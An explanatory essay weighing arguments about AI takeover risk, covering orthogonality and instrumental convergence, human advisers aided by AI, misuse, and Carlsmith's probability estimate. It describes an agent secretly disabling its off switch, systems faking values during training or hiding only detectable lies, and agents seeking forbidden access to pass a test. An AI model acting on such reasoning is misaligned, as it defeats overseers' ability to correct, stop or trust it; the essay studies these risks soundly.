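Even a very capable agent needs a reason to act against people. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker says stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees no reason a clever machine would want to depose its masters.

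LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI has no survival instinct, or the impulse to dominate that comes with it, because it never had to evolve. Animals that fought for survival and rank tended to leave more offspring, so their descendants inherited the urge to fight. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that AI does undergo a kind of selection, but one more like domestication, because designers, customers and regulators decide which systems survive and mostly favour friendly, cooperative ones.

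Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for conquest. The comparison with domestication is less reassuring, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Carlsmith points out that if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies the developers would detect.

Pinker also expected people to have plenty of time to correct mistakes, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That may have been a fair description in 2015, but it isn't now. People still correct systems between releases, but they have much less time to do it.

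### Bostrom's two theses

Pinker and Bostrom agree, perhaps surprisingly, that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Pinker as saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* similarly holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. *The Selfish Machine* notes that an intelligent system might even have no aims at all and do nothing.

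Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing but does not make it try to win. Intelligence therefore guarantees neither hostility nor kindness. But the thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith adds, crediting Chalmers, that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice.

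So the thesis doesn't show how likely bad aims are, and Grace thinks the danger may be smaller than people suppose. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs hardly ever does. A system that learned human values from many examples might similarly get them nearly right, and that might be good enough, since people's values also differ from one another's. She makes one important exception for a system that only pretends to share our values during training, because its real aims could be almost anything.

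Bostrom's other claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that most final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Grace gives the example of two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get their way, since everything could be a red cube, but if each might fail for lack of energy, they have a reason to fight over it.

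A machine could likewise resist being switched off without any survival instinct. Suppose an agent has a year-long job, and its operators have a 10% chance of switching it off before it finishes. If it secretly disables the switch, it will finish unless they catch it, in which case they will stop it for good. An agent whose only goal was to finish would disable the switch whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10%. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker has argued about AI for years without addressing this idea.

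The same example shows how much the thesis leaves open. With good monitoring, the agent does better by leaving the switch alone. An agent that also cared about obeying its operators might leave it alone however likely tampering was to succeed. The goal's time horizon matters too. Grace says that someone in the middle of a timed chess game has no reason to gather resources to invest in better chess. She adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build machines that do.

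The thesis has some mathematical support. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that the best strategies in certain simplified worlds tend to gain power or keep options open, but they caution that trained systems may not follow the best strategy. The attack on Hugging Face is a real case of agents seeking forbidden access merely to pass a test. It fits Bostrom's account better than a story about dominance, but it doesn't show that agents generally seek lasting power.

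### People advised by the second-best AI

A machine whose aims conflicted with ours would still have to defeat us. Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI, points out that a person can get about an even chance against a chess computer by running a copy of the same program and playing the moves it recommends. He thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, and that rival companies will catch up within months. People could also copy a leading model and give the copies different goals. For Lee, the main question is whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

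This is a good reply to anyone who imagines one brilliant machine facing people who have only their own intelligence. People also start with the money, factories and armies, so their advisers could be slightly worse than the machine they opposed, but not much worse. In chess, a player rated 100 points below an opponent scores about 36% of the available points on average, and one rated 400 points below scores about 9%.

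A lead of a few months could mean a small gap or a huge one, depending on how fast ability grows. Suppose ability could be measured on a scale and doubled every year. A rival three months behind would have 84% of the leader's ability. If AI sped up research so much that ability doubled every month, a rival three months behind would have only an eighth. Carlsmith makes the general point that a shorter lead can bring a larger advantage when progress is faster.

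Advisers are also much less useful if they share faults. If each adviser overlooked a dangerous plan 20% of the time, three advisers whose mistakes were independent would all overlook it 0.8% of the time, while three copies with the same blind spot would all overlook it 20% of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that systems built on the same models or data may share weaknesses. Giving a copy new instructions, as Lee suggests, wouldn't necessarily remove a fault it acquired in training. Models from different companies should share fewer faults, although these companies train on much of the same text.

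People also have to act on the advice in time. Grace compares a person who is good at mental arithmetic with one who has to find a calculator. The difference hardly matters for a large financial decision, which takes much longer than finding a calculator. She thinks people with good AI tools might keep up with independent AI systems in big, slow projects such as advanced science, but not in contests where the situation changes quickly. If an attack on a computer network lasted minutes, defenders might have to let their own AI act without their approval, and they would then depend on its aims as well as its advice.

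Competition between AI systems wouldn't necessarily help people. Carlsmith notes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. If most of the capable systems had aims that conflicted with ours, people could lose control even while those systems competed. Lee's argument therefore depends on at least some of the advisers being trustworthy.

Opposition could still succeed. Carlsmith thinks early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans, and he notes that people have held back from cloning humans. But the power to switch a system off is less useful when nobody can manage without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal authority to stop a system but has no workable alternative. A hospital that had let an AI run its wards for ten years might no longer have enough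 staff who knew how to run them.

### Obedient machines and dangerous people

Even if a machine has no aims of its own and does exactly what its user asks, the two premises still support the case for serious danger, because some users want to hurt people.

One of Lee's own examples shows how this could happen. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power themselves, but their intelligence made Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman more powerful. A dictator with a million obedient artificial physicists would not need any of them to be ambitious in order to gain power from their work.

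Sienicki and Sienicki explain that in cases of misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal and the system may work exactly as that person intends. More obedient machines would reduce the danger from conflicting aims but not the danger from misuse. Lee counts on defenders being able to give a copy new goals easily, but a criminal could do the same. Developers have to limit who can use a system and train it to refuse some requests, which makes it less than perfectly obedient.

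How much a machine adds to the danger depends on what the same person could do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that any claim about added danger needs this comparison, and that good answers to scientific questions don't show that a user could do the laboratory work. The trial with novices, in which language models brought no clear benefit, supports their caution. The trial is less reassuring about attacks on computer networks, which don't require manual skill.

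Restricting access to a few organisations would keep the most powerful systems away from most criminals, but it could give those organisations enormous political power. Wider access would avoid that but make misuse harder to monitor. Sienicki and Sienicki don't consider either arrangement automatically safe. A government that relied on obedient machines, or a fully automated company, would also have fewer people who could refuse a terrible order.

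### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

It is tempting to give each addition a probability and multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people deploy very capable agents, a 30% chance that some of these have aims that seriously conflict with ours, and a 20% chance that opposition fails. These numbers are invented, but the method is common:

$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.048$$

The answer, about 5%, is correct only if opposition fails 20% of the time *in the cases where aims conflict*. That may not be so, because whatever makes one step go wrong can make the next go wrong too. Suppose that checking a machine's aims is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and that the two steps are independent within each case:

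| Checking a machine's aims is | Aims conflict | Opposition fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Easy | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 9% |

The averages are still 30% and 20%, but both things happen together 9% of the time, more than the 6% we get by multiplying the averages. Multiplying 9% by the 80% chance of deployment gives a total of 7.2%, one and a half times the first answer. Multiplying the averages can also give a result that is too high. For example, if an early machine with bad aims did frightening but limited damage, governments might become much more careful, which would make opposition less likely to fail.

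Carlsmith published the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021. He estimated each of his premises on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, which is the correct way to do it:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems that understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
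| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He raised this 5% estimate to above 10% in May 2022, and both figures are now several years old. Recent progress in AI bears most directly on his first premise, but even if that premise were certain, the product would rise only to about 8%. Most of the room for disagreement is in the premises about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could regain control.

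Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in the method. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may estimate the later ones as if they hadn't. The number of steps also affects the result, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 35% from a ten-step argument, however strong it is. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

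When he put in low and high figures for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that he talks about AI mostly with people who worry about it, which may have influenced his estimates.

Finally, a product of this kind covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people might also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without any single catastrophe. To estimate the total risk, one would have to add the chances of these other routes without counting the same disaster twice.
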